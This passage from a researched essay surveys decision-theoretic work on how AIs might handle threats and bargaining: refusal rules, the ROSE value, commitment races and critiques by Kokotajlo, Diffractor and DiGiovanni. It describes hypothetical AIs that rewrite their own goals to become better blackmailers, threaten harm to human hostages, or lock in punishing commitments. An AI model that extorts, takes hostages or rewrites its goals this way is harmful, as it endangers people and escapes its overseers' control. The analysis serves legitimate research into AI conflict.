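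The case for refusal doesn't depend on who wins that dispute. An agent that cares only about the effects of its actions, but expects to meet extortionists, can change itself beforehand. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might publicly rewrite its utility function (the measure of how much it values each outcome) so that it rated giving in to blackmail as terrible. Extortionists who believed in the change would probably leave it alone. To Alice, a Bob who has rewritten himself looks much the same as a Bob who refuses on principle. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* adds that a reputation for refusing can be a reputation for reasoning systematically, though economists might see it as one for useful irrationality.

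The reasoning that protects an agent from extortion can also let it extort from agents that reason differently. *Ultimatum Game* considers an updateless Responder facing a causal Proposer that can simulate it. The Responder's best policy is to reject everything below $9, and the Proposer, discovering this in its simulation, offers $9. When two updateless agents meet, each wants the other to take its policy as given, and *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that nobody has derived a formal solution. It is therefore unclear whether threateners could use this reasoning against refusers, and whether both sides would converge on an outcome without threats. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for expecting this overconfident.

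### Refusing some of the time

Refusing every unfair demand is dangerous when honest agents can disagree about what is fair. If one thinks its share should be $5 and the other offers $4.99, both get nothing. But accepting slightly unfair demands encourages everyone to make them.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looked for something in between. Suppose two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each program earns 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Over the four rounds, each earns 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one program insists on defecting in a single round while the other cooperates in all four, which would give the insistent program 14 and its partner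 9. The partner should refuse, even though 9 is more than the 8 it would earn if both always defected, because otherwise every program that reads its code will offer it this deal and no other.

But suppose the insistent program sincerely believes that 13 for itself and 11 for its partner would be fair. The partner can safely accept a compromise that gives the insistent program 11 and the partner 10. Both get more than 8, but the insistent program gets less than the 12 it could have had by asking for an equal split. Yudkowsky's informal principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* later put this idea into mathematical form.

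Yudkowsky's later version uses chance. You and another player are dividing 12 tokens, and you think 6 each would be fair. The other player proposes to keep 7 and give you 5. You accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The other player then averages slightly less than 6 tokens, so it gains nothing by asking for more, while you still get 5 tokens about 86% of the time. The more the other player asks for, the less it should get on average. Yudkowsky stresses that this isn't retaliation. A player that made an honest mistake about fairness loses very little.

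Mikhail Samin has extended the rule to threats in general. Let A be what the threatener gets if you yield, D what it gets if you refuse, and F what it would get from a fair deal. If you yield with probability p, the threatener averages pA + (1 − p)D. This is less than F as long as

p < (F − D) / (A − D).

Samin's main example is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. A fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. Against a driver committed to going straight, the formula gives a 102/105 chance of swerving, or about 97%. The table compares this with the division of 12 tokens and with two of Alice's possible demands, for which F is zero because her fair share of Bob's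 money is nothing.

| Situation | A | D | F | Target yields with probability just below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer keeps 7 of 12 tokens | 7 | 0 | 6 | 86% |
| Chicken against a driver who won't swerve | 5 | −100 | 2 | 97% |
| Alice demands $1,000 | 1,000 | −500 | 0 | 33% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 9,000 | −500 | 0 | 5% |

The rule requires fewer refusals in the first two cases, because both players can gain from a deal and the greedy one loses a lot if it breaks down. In pure extortion, the threatener deserves nothing and may lose little by carrying out the threat. The target then has to refuse most of the time, or nearly always if the demand is large. The rule therefore avoids the least destruction in cases of pure extortion, which are the ones this debate is about.

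A threatener can also benefit from chance. In a model by Schwarz and Sonin (2004), an aggressor demands concessions from a weaker party, and neither can commit to future actions. The aggressor's bargaining power increases greatly if it can take a visible step that leads to war with some probability.

### Do refusers get better offers?

People already behave a little like this. *Ultimatum Game* lists how often Responders in one study accepted different shares of $10, and from those figures one can work out what each offer was worth to the Proposer:

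| Offer to Responder | Share of Responders who accept | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

Proposers don't gain by making low offers to Responders who refuse them, and 85% of Proposers offer at least $4. This is decent evidence that a widespread willingness to refuse leads to better offers. But refusing costs the Responder at most a few dollars in this game, and people might act differently if they stood to lose everything.

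The people in the study also reject low offers much more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires. A 29% chance of rejection is enough to make offering $3 less profitable than making a fair offer, but they rejected $3 offers 55% of the time. The page suggests that tougher Responders have to reject more often to make up for "doves", who accept low offers more readily. Suppose most Responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which earns the Proposer $4.90 on average, just less than the $5 from a fair offer. Doves accept it 90% of the time, which earns the Proposer $6.30. If more than one Responder in 14 is a dove and the Proposer can't tell which, offering everybody $3 earns more than offering everybody a fair split.

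Extortion works the same way. If more than a third of the people Alice meets would pay and she can't recognise the others, she threatens everybody, and the refusers lose everything they own. A refuser is safe only if threateners can tell that it will refuse, or if refusers are so common that threatening everybody isn't worthwhile.

### What refusal costs if the threat comes anyway

If Bob follows the formula and Alice threatens him anyway, perhaps because she has misjudged him, he pays $1,000 about a third of the time and loses $10,000 the rest of the time. His average loss is about $7,000, compared with $1,000 if he always paid. In Chicken against an unbending opponent, a driver who swerves 97% of the time averages about −3.8, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving. The opponent averages just under 2 and so loses almost nothing by being unreasonable.

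Because that margin is so thin, a small misjudgement by Alice can defeat the rule. If Bob pays just under one third of the time, threatening him loses her only pennies on average. If she mistakenly believes that he pays 40% of the time, she expects to gain $100, so she threatens him and probably ends up pressing the button. Bob can guard against small misjudgements by refusing more often, but then he loses more if she threatens him anyway. Both the protection and the potential loss are greatest if he always refuses.

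To use the formula, the target must also know the threatener's payoffs. Suppose Bob believes that pressing the button costs Alice $500, when it really costs her $100. He pays a third of the time, when he should pay no more than about 9% of the time, and each threat earns her roughly $267 on average. Alice therefore has a reason to exaggerate what her threats cost her. If she can back down for free after a refusal, D is zero and Bob should never pay. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse, though this exposes the target to the full harm whenever the threatener is serious.

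A Proposer can also exploit the rule by making a second offer. It might first propose to keep $9 of the $10, which the Responder accepts with a probability just under 5/9. If the Responder declines, the Proposer offers an equal split. The Proposer then averages about $7.20 and the Responder about $2.80. The Responder could defend itself by rejecting every opening offer and applying the rule only to the last one. It could also never reconsider after a refusal, but it would then lose good deals when the Proposer has honestly changed its mind, for instance after finding that its alternatives were worse than it thought.

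If Bob is an AI that protects people and Alice threatens to harm them, each refusal puts those people at risk. A policy of refusing benefits them if it prevents enough threats, but they suffer when it fails. This is one reason some researchers would rather give AIs surrogate goals, so that threats are aimed at something harmless.

### A bargaining rule that doesn't reward better weapons

AIs might agree on a method of dividing gains that gives threateners nothing, so that each target doesn't have to work out when to refuse. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor has looked for such a method, starting from a fault in the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, a solution for games in which the players can pay each other.

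Under the CoCo value, each side names what it will do if talks fail, which fixes what each gets without a deal (the disagreement point). The two then choose the outcome with the largest total and split the gain over that point equally. Each side therefore does best to name the fallback that maximises its own payoff minus the other's, so hurting the other side by a dollar is worth as much as gaining one. Diffractor points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that if you gain an option that you don't care about but the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500.

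Alice's button makes a bigger difference. Her fallback is to press it, which would leave her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. Not pressing it saves $10,500, which they split equally, so she ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250. If the button also put Bob $10,000 in debt, she would end up with $19,750 and he would have $250. Alice doesn't press the button in either case, but splitting the savings this way gives everyone a reason to invent more harmful threats.

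Diffractor traces the fault to a seemingly harmless assumption behind the CoCo value, that having more options never leaves a player worse off. In Chicken, any sensible opponent swerves for a driver whose car never had a steering wheel. If the car had a wheel, the opponent would expect the driver to take turns swerving, so the extra option leaves the driver worse off. An opponent can sensibly give way to a driver who never had a choice and still refuse to give way to one who did.

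Diffractor's first repair was to count only fallbacks that each side would want to carry out, given the other's. If talks break down, Alice would rather not spend $500 on pressing the button, so the disagreement point is $10,000 each and Bob owes her nothing. But many games have a range of such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them. A commenter raised a deeper objection, that an updateless agent might well carry out a punishment that also hurts itself, because it does better overall by having that policy. The repair assumes that threateners will do whatever suits them once talks have failed, whereas the usual case for refusing threats assumes that targets won't reason this way. Anyone who accepts both assumptions has to explain why only targets can hold to a policy when following it hurts them.

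The later ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction) avoids having to choose a fallback. For two players it works like this:

1. Give Alice the initiative. She chooses a move on the assumption that Bob will simply do what is best for himself in reply. She can pay him just enough to do what is best for the two of them together instead, and she keeps whatever remains.
2. Bob may then propose an even better joint plan, as long as Alice gets at least as much as she could have secured in the first step. He keeps the rest.
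3. Repeat this with Bob holding the initiative, and average the two results.

The button doesn't help Alice when she has the initiative. If she leaves it alone, the two own $20,000 between them and Bob won't settle for less than $10,000, so she gets $10,000. If she presses it, Bob would settle for nothing, but only $9,500 is left for her to take. Pressing the button lowers the amount Bob would accept, but it lowers the total by at least as much. When Bob has the initiative, Alice also gets $10,000, because she can have that much by doing nothing. The ROSE value therefore gives each of them $10,000. This would be true even if the button were more destructive or cost her nothing to press.

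Diffractor proved in general that the ROSE values do not change when every player has buttons that destroy other players' utility, even if players can press them at no loss to themselves and alongside any other move. This holds for any number of players and however destructive the buttons are. In the simpler case where Alice can do nothing except pay Bob, Diffractor also showed that the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five reasonable conditions, one of which is resistance to these buttons.

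However, the buttons in the theorem do the same damage whatever the victim does, whereas in extortion Alice presses the button only if Bob doesn't pay. Suppose she can rig the button to go off unless he hands over $1,000. When she has the initiative, Bob's best reply is to pay, so she ends up with $11,000. When he has the initiative, he keeps his money and she ends up with $10,000. Her average is $10,500, so the threat is worth $500 to her. If she could demand nearly everything he owns, it would be worth nearly $5,000.

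Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still benefit the threatener somewhat under ROSE, and presents the method only as an improvement on the CoCo value. The threatener's reward now depends on how much it can obtain, and no longer grows without limit as the threatened harm gets worse. This matters if humans are the hostages, because once a threat is bad enough to make the target give in, the threatener gains nothing by making it worse. Diffractor later reported finding another method that provably withstands conditional threats, but said that much work on it remained.

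The theorem shows that a fairly threat-resistant way of dividing gains exists, but not that AIs would use it. Diffractor has not derived the ROSE value from simpler assumptions about how agents behave, and an AI that does better under another method may refuse to adopt the ROSE value.

### Telling threats from hazards and warnings

An agent that refuses threats has to distinguish them from other dangers. If a boulder is rolling towards your car, you should swerve, because the boulder's path doesn't depend on a prediction of what you'll do. *Ultimatum Game* makes the same point with a field that yields a disappointing amount of grain, which nobody should reject as an unfair offer. The natural test is whether the danger exists because somebody expected you to give in.

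That can be hard to find out. Suppose a fault will wipe out Bob's accounts unless he buys a $1,000 repair, and he suspects that the repair company caused it. If he treats every fault as a disguised threat and refuses to pay, he loses an extra $9,000 each time the fault is genuine. If he always buys the repair, sabotage becomes profitable. A superintelligence would be better than Bob at tracing the cause of a fault, but the saboteur might also be a superintelligence.

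Warnings cause a similar problem. A sensible refuser still gives in to warnings, such as a mortgage lender's, so a threatener gains by passing its threats off as warnings, most convincingly by making them true. If Alice alters herself so that she enjoys Bob's losses, she no longer needs any other reason to press the button. Samin answers that Bob should still refuse if she acquired the taste to extract concessions. But Bob would have to know her history to tell this apart from spite that she picked up by accident in training.

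Miller and colleagues doubt that an AI could easily write a definition of blackmail into its goals, because it isn't obvious where to draw the line. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, insisting on $80 seems close to blackmail, while insisting on $50 seems reasonable. A barista who won't hand over a coffee until you have paid $3.95 is doing ordinary business. An AI that defined blackmail too broadly might also become unable to bribe some of its enemies into becoming allies, which it may want to do.

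A refuser also needs some defence against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens an astronomical harm that he almost certainly can't cause. If the harm is large enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he could cause it may seem to justify paying him. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could make itself immune by ceasing to care about such remote possibilities when someone uses them for extortion, or by starting to value revenge on anyone who tries this. The second change would make the AI more willing to carry out threats of its own.

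### Agents that turn themselves into rocks

Suppose that instead of arguing with Bob, Alice becomes a machine that follows a fixed rule, which nothing he does can change. In the game with $10, the rule might be to reject every offer that gives the machine less than $9. Discussions of decision theory often describe such a machine as a rock with "$9" painted on it. An agent that can't change the rule does best to take the remaining $1, so the rock gets $9, which is more than most clever agents would get.

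*Ultimatum Game* answers that the machine's origin matters. If the machine is a natural feature of the world, a player should take the $1. If somebody designed it, the player should offer it $9 no more than about 55% of the time, so that it averages slightly less than $5. Otherwise any agent able to modify itself would have a reason to turn into such a machine before the game. The same applies if Alice sends an employee to collect the money without authority to negotiate. Someone still profits if the employee succeeds, and Bob should respond to that person's incentives.

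Bob's policy deters agents who understand how he would respond from building a rock, because they would foresee that it earns less than a fair deal. The policy does less about a rock that already exists. Suppose Alice turned herself into one because she expected most agents she met to give in, and she never considered Bob. His refusal can't undo that, though it can still be worthwhile if others are watching, or if many agents who might become rocks can predict agents like him. But if the rock stands for a threat to harm people, those people suffer when he refuses, however sound his policy is in general.

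### Extortion in front of an audience

A threatener may have a reason to go ahead with a threat even if it knows that its target will refuse. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an extortionist with twenty targets. If one resists, the extortionist publishes that target's photos or burns down its shop, and the other nineteen learn that the threats are serious. The extortionist might hope for one refusal, since it would lose less by punishing one target than by accepting reluctant half-payments from all twenty.

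If one of Alice's twenty targets refuses and the other nineteen pay, she spends $500 to press the button and collects $19,000. As long as the remaining targets pay when they see refusers punished, she makes a profit even if thirteen refuse, because seven payments of $1,000 exceed thirteen punishments at $500 each. She gives up only when at least fourteen refuse. An individual target gains little by announcing that it never gives in, because she would punish it to influence the others.

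Defenders of refusal can reply that Armstrong's extortionist needs some targets to give in. If all twenty are advanced agents that refuse no matter what they see happen to others, punishing one will not sway the rest. That seems right, but it changes the claim to say that refusal protects a population only if enough of its agents refuse. An extortionist might still punish an advanced AI living among weaker ones to frighten them into giving in.

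Armstrong contrasts extortion with "brinksmanship", which means threatening to blow up a deal unless its terms improve. A reputation for wrecking deals drives partners away, because they can take their business elsewhere, whereas the victims of an extortionist can't opt out. Insisting on fair terms is therefore much safer than resisting extortion. Armstrong also expects the result for extortion to depend on how many extortionists and targets there are:

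| Extortionists | Targets | What Armstrong expects |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No clear best strategy; much depends on the individuals, as in the Cold War |
| One | Many | Extortion works well and is hard to resist |
| Many | One | The target gains by refusing, as governments do with terrorists |
| Many | Many | Hard to predict, with several fairly stable patterns possible |

The refusal argument is most convincing when a single target faces many possible extortionists. The target has a strong reason to protect its reputation for refusing, and the extortionists have no other victims to impress. Behaviour still varies in such cases, and a commenter notes that France has paid ransoms while Israel has sent in commandos. A situation in which several AIs of similar strength could all threaten one another would be closest to the last row of the table, for which Armstrong makes no firm prediction.

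### Gaining from both sides of a threat

Miller and colleagues see no reason for AIs to improve only their defences. An AI that can rewrite its goals to resist blackmail can also rewrite them to become a better blackmailer. A victim gives in only if it believes both that refusing will bring the harm and that giving in will prevent it. A blackmailing AI could make both beliefs reasonable by visibly changing its goals so that it would hate to break its word. Changing its goals can also help an AI in ordinary bargaining. If it would find anything less than $80 of a $100 prize unbearable, its partner will probably give it $80. If both AIs have made this change, they can't agree on a split and both get nothing.

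They expect an AI to make changes like these when it cares how others treat it, others can at least partly observe its goals, and the change serves its existing goals. An AI much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to make them. So the AIs most likely to make themselves immune to threats are also the most likely to equip themselves to threaten others, since both depend on having rivals that are powerful enough to matter and can at least partly observe their goals.

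They also don't assume that competition will produce one ideal type of agent. Suppose AIs can be aggressive or passive. An aggressive AI does best against a passive one, but two aggressive AIs do terribly against each other. Aggressive AIs therefore do better than passive ones only while they are rare, so neither type can take over completely. With the payoffs from Chicken above, the two types do equally well when about 5% of agents are aggressive. Roughly one meeting in 430 would be between two aggressive agents, and neither would swerve.

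## Commitments made without knowing the other side's

Two aggressive AIs crash because each fixed its policy before it knew whom it would meet. AIs that choose their commitments freely can end up in the same position. If Alice is visibly committed when Bob decides, he has to take her commitment as given, so she gains by committing first, and the same is true for Bob. If each commits before hearing what the other has done, they may lock in incompatible demands, even though neither is spiteful or has anything to hide.

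*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a race between "consequentialists", used narrowly to mean agents that look only at the expected results of their actions and don't care how the situation arose. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can largely control the other, as in the game of Chicken, where the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins.

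Which agent commits "first" depends on what each had learned about the other when it committed, and has little to do with the time at which it did so. If Alice binds herself on Monday, and Bob binds himself on Tuesday without having heard about it, her commitment had no more influence on him than if she had made it on Wednesday, and now neither can back down.

### A bet that both sides can lose

Suppose two AIs, A and B, want the same resource, and each must decide whether to insist on most of it or be willing to yield. The table gives A's payoff first in each cell.

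| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| A insists | 80, 20 | −10, −10 |

A has to commit without knowing what B will do. If A thinks B will yield with probability q, insisting is worth 80q − 10(1 − q) = 90q − 10 on average, and yielding is worth 50q + 20(1 − q) = 30q + 20. Insisting is therefore better whenever A thinks B is more than 50% likely to yield. If A puts the chance at 60%, insisting is worth 44 and yielding 38, so A insists. If B believes the same about A, B insists too, and each gets −10.

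A commitment is miscalibrated when it relies on a belief about other agents that doesn't match how they behave. One crash doesn't prove miscalibration, since an agent that correctly expects others to yield 60% of the time will still sometimes meet one that doesn't. But if every AI held this belief, every AI would insist and none would yield, so the belief would be wrong.

Accurate beliefs would reduce the damage but not eliminate it. Suppose exactly half of all AIs yield and everybody knows this. Insisting and yielding are then equally good, so nobody has a reason to change. Both sides still insist in a quarter of meetings between strangers, and the average payoff is 35. They could average 50 by tossing a coin to decide who yields, but they would have to arrange that before either had committed.

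The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Neither can find out what the other has done until after a delay, and by then both have done so and the successors' demands add up to 120%.

### Why more intelligence might not end the race

An obvious objection is that any capable AI would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that an AI wants to learn and think more before doing anything drastic, but also wants to commit early, while it can still influence others who are learning about it. The AIs would do better as a group if they all waited, but each does better by committing a little sooner. So an AI may bind itself when it knows much less than it will later, and it can't undo the commitment once it knows better.

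In Kokotajlo's main example, nobody sets out to exploit anyone. Two AIs think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying slightly differently. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

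Both solutions are standard ways to divide something fairly. The Nash solution picks the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of hardware, they get nothing if they disagree, and B has no use for more than 50 units. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, because no other division has a larger product. But A could have hoped for 100 units and B for only 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of the maximum for each. If each AI favours the solution that gives it more, they ask for about 117 units between them, and each regards the other as a bully.

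More intelligence might not settle this, since economists can derive each solution from a short list of plausible conditions. Conditional commitments help only in part. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested that an AI could commit to working out a shared picture of the facts with each future partner and then applying an agreed solution. That would let it keep learning, but it would still have to decide in advance which solutions to accept. Another commenter suggested commitments with exceptions for unforeseen cases. Kokotajlo answered that finding the right exceptions could take a very long time. Along the way, the AI might realise that some kind of agent will threaten it whatever it does, and give in by making an exception for that agent.

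Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo thinks AIs may differ in several ways. A human can rarely choose to be bound by a lifelong vow of revenge, while an AI might only have to edit its code. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human. An AI may also see little value in a reputation for toughness if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. And humans do threaten and fight each other, especially where there is no government. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to carry out the threat.

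Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, but doesn't claim that they are the default outcome. The essay contains no estimate of how often AIs would race to commit. Its argument is strongest for agents that fit its narrow definition, and Kokotajlo has since said in discussion that agents worthy of being called rational will probably handle these situations gracefully. The remaining worry is that the AIs people build may not be that rational when they first have to commit.

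### The threatener can use the same argument

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get caught in such races. A target that refuses unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable gives nobody a reason to commit early. But this works only if the other side adjusts its demands to the target's policy. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and said that everyone who had tried seemed to get stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution ought to have.

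But a threatener can make the same argument for committing to threats. Bob wants to refuse whatever Alice has committed to, because if she can predict this, she has no reason to threaten him. Alice wants to threaten him whatever he has resolved to do, because if he can predict this, he has no reason to resolve to refuse. Each policy works if the other side adapts to it, but if neither side adapts, Bob refuses and Alice presses the button.

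The philosopher Derek Parfit described both dispositions in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The slave escapes by becoming a "threat-ignorer". Parfit remarks that this works only because the bomber had foolishly failed to threaten to ignore such a change. Later, the bomber briefly forgets that the former slave has changed and demands a coconut. The former slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

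An agent can also try to avoid learning about the other side's commitments. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that a blindfolded driver can't see whether the other driver still has a steering wheel, so the other driver gains nothing by throwing it away. But a blindfolded driver has to guess what the other will do, and if both are blindfolded and each guesses that the other will swerve, they crash.

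So the case for threat resistance needs something that favours targets over threateners, and there are several possible factors. Demands for an equal share are compatible with more of the agents one might meet than demands for nearly everything, so DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be unusual. Evolution also tends to produce agents that value symmetrical kinds of fairness for their own sake. Targets have a common interest in making extortion fail, so they may cooperate against it. The more refusers an AI expects to meet, the less it gains by committing to threats, particularly if others might join forces against it.

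Other differences favour the threatener. If Alice and Bob clash over the button, she loses $500 and he loses $10,000, so he has much more reason to back down. An AI with little to lose might accept risks that most agents would find absurd. A target that suspects some threateners are already committed also has less reason to refuse everybody, because a committed threatener will carry out the threat. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that if AIs could inspect each other's decision-making, aggressive commitments might become more credible and therefore more tempting.

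Nobody has shown what the combined effect of these considerations is. Kokotajlo suspects that some of them favour fairness, but is far from confident that they are strong enough to solve the problem. Together they could plausibly make threats uncommon, but the sceptical claim that nobody makes threats would require a much larger advantage for targets, or some reason why nearly all powerful agents would think alike.

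### Agreeing on a theory doesn't settle the demands

Many people on forums such as LessWrong expect advanced agents to reason alike. In a 2023 post, DiGiovanni examines the arguments for this view and finds a gap in each.

DiGiovanni begins by observing that conflict leaves everyone involved worse off. But an agent has to choose before it knows the outcome. A strategy can be the best one "ex ante", meaning given what the agent knows when it chooses, and still lead to a result that everyone would have avoided "ex post", meaning once the outcome is known. In the game above, each AI estimated that insisting was worth 44 to it and yielding was worth 38. Both ended up with −10. At least one of them may have started with a bad estimate, but the result doesn't show that either made an error in reasoning.

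Sceptics also point out that conditional commitments can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni agrees, and adds that even purely causal agents can make them. But the Prisoner's Dilemma, as people usually present it, is a collective action problem, in which both sides want the same outcome and lack only a way to reach it, which better technology can provide. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes would avoid waste and the two sides disagree about which to choose, as when one AI wants an 80–20 split and the other wants 20–80. Making both more capable doesn't obviously help, because each AI's obstacle is the other, which is also becoming more capable.

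The usual proposal is for every AI to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. DiGiovanni supposes, for the sake of argument, that all fair-minded agents would settle on the same idea of fairness. The proposal then prevents conflict if nearly every powerful agent adopts it. It could also work if agents that don't adopt it choose the best response to those that do. But a fair agent deliberately avoids adapting its policy to other agents, because they could exploit it if it did, so it can't be very confident that they will adapt to it.

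Nearly all powerful agents might adopt the proposal independently if each reasoned so similarly to the others that its own choice determined theirs, as with two copies of one program. Logical decision theories tell an agent to take such links into account. DiGiovanni replies that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, which is everything that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice. Two AIs may hold the same theory and still differ in how they model the situation, which evidence about each other they find most important, and how they simplify calculations that are too large to do exactly. In the game above, both could use the same formula to compare insisting with yielding, but the formula doesn't determine the value of q. If they reach values of 55% and 70% by unrelated reasoning, they both insist.

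The best bargaining procedure depends on whom one bargains with, so competition may not eliminate all but one. An AI will learn to push hard if it has mostly dealt with agents that give in easily, and to give way if it has dealt with stubborn ones. Two highly capable AIs with different histories could therefore have learned different procedures, each well suited to the agents it had met. They may also have to make important commitments long before their reasoning is close to perfect.

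DiGiovanni also discusses a way to apply Yudkowsky's principle that a side should accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than under a fair one. Each side lists fallback offers that follow the principle, and if their opening offers clash, they move down their lists until their offers are compatible. But one side may have reason not to use the scheme. Suppose "Clippy", an AI with goals hostile to ours, is confident that "Friendly", an AI with good goals, would normally back down. If Clippy joins the scheme, Friendly no longer has to fear a disastrous fight and may open with a bolder demand, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise not to ask for more if Clippy joins, but the promise is credible only if Clippy can verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise, which may be hard.

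An updateless agent can wait and then act as a wiser version of its past self would have wanted. DiGiovanni accepts that this might save an AI from some mistakes, such as overlooking a fair solution it would have been happy to use. But it does not rule out rash commitments, because such an agent also ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position, including the other side's demand. Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are back to playing Chicken without looking. Each has an incentive to insist if, before learning anything about this rival, it expected that the rival would probably yield.

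DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, largely because fair demands are safer, and objects only to the claim that they are certain to avoid it. The arguments support this modest conclusion well. They show how capable agents could clash without being foolish, but give little indication of how often this would happen.

### Choosing what to know

In the simple game, each AI makes a single choice without looking. DiGiovanni's June 2026 model gives them more freedom. It divides their dealings at the moment when both first know which bargaining program the other has committed to. After that moment the programs do the bargaining, and the AIs either agree on compatible demands or take whatever action they had planned in case talks failed. Most of the interesting decisions come earlier, when each AI can repeatedly do one of three things:

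- bind itself, wholly or in part, for example by ruling out any share below 50% while leaving the rest open
- open or close a channel, such as a trusted server, through which it would learn of the other's commitments
- prepare, by thinking more or by developing better ways to make commitments

An AI in this model can protect its most important interests early and leave the details until it knows more. This weakens the claim that racing forces AIs into rigid and ill-considered demands. But the AIs also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program and can't yet prove that she will. If Bob thinks she is watching, he may commit to a high demand in the meantime, hoping that she will adapt to it. She can discourage him by visibly closing her channel until her program is ready, but he may do the same.

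In the model, all commitments are fully credible and nobody has private information, so any conflict must have another cause. The model leaves out reputation because only two agents interact at a time. Unlike most of game theory, it doesn't assume that the agents have accurate beliefs about each other or end up in a Nash equilibrium.

DiGiovanni explains that last choice in a follow-up post, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, which considers three ways Bob might try to make his demands fit Alice's. One is to look at her program before choosing his own. But her program might demand more if he has looked, since an agent that looks is probably planning to adapt. In the game above, he has no reason to look if her program insists whenever he has, because he could then do no better than yield and take 20. If he doesn't look, he can get at least 20 by yielding, and insisting has an expected payoff of 44 if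 he thinks her program is 60% likely to yield to someone who hasn't looked.

Bob's second option is to choose without looking, but to use a program that lowers its demands if they clash with Alice's. Her program could contain a clause against this too, demanding more from any program that backs down. Finally, he could hope that he and Alice think so much alike that their demands will match. But two AIs that share a theory may follow different procedures, and even two with the same procedure may have seen different evidence. DiGiovanni argues only that none of these methods is guaranteed to prevent clashes, and stresses that clashes are neither inevitable nor always rational.

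To reach a Nash equilibrium reliably, AIs would need a good idea of each other's strategies, but they have a reason to commit before they get it. One objection is that rational agents learn from experience, and economists have proved that players who keep learning end up in equilibrium under certain conditions. DiGiovanni answers that an AI's record may be a poor guide to its next commitment. The AI made its past choices when it believed different things about other agents, and the stakes may have been much lower and the setting less lawless.

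Sceptics also object that a rational AI could predict other rational AIs by asking what it would do in their place. DiGiovanni finds it more plausible that rational agents fall into several clusters, and that only members of the same cluster can predict each other this way. If there were two clusters of equal size, half of all random meetings would be between agents that couldn't predict each other this way. Both views are conjectures about minds that don't exist yet, but the sceptics make the stronger assumption, that all these minds would belong to one cluster.

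### Is there any hurry?

A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), rejects the idea that AIs must commit in haste. An AI needs to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, but it chooses when to read it, so it can take its time. The only other deadline is that it must commit before it has thought so much that nobody else has the computing power to work out its decision. The post also dismisses thought experiments in which an agent as simple as a rock wins by committing at once, arguing that such agents have no power unless something more intelligent made them.

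The post mostly concerns distant AIs that learn about each other by running simulations, which either AI can decline to do. AIs that share a world have less control over what they learn. A rival can announce its commitment without being asked, or start taking the disputed hardware while the other side is still thinking. The argument therefore removes much of the time pressure between distant AIs, but less of it between AIs that interact directly.

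Its second idea applies in both cases. AIs that commit without seeing each other's commitments can make their punishments proportional, so the outcome need not be total victory or total war. In the post's example, two AIs each commit to taking a certain share of a pie. If each commits to 49%, both get what they wanted, and they can divide the remaining 2% under backup rules. Now suppose each commits to 51% and promises to destroy whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%.

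They start with 50% each. Each destroys one point of the other's share, which leaves 49%. Each is now two points short of its target, so each destroys another point, which leaves 48%. They are now further short and destroy more, until they settle at 47% each. Together they lose 6% of the pie, which is far better than a war.

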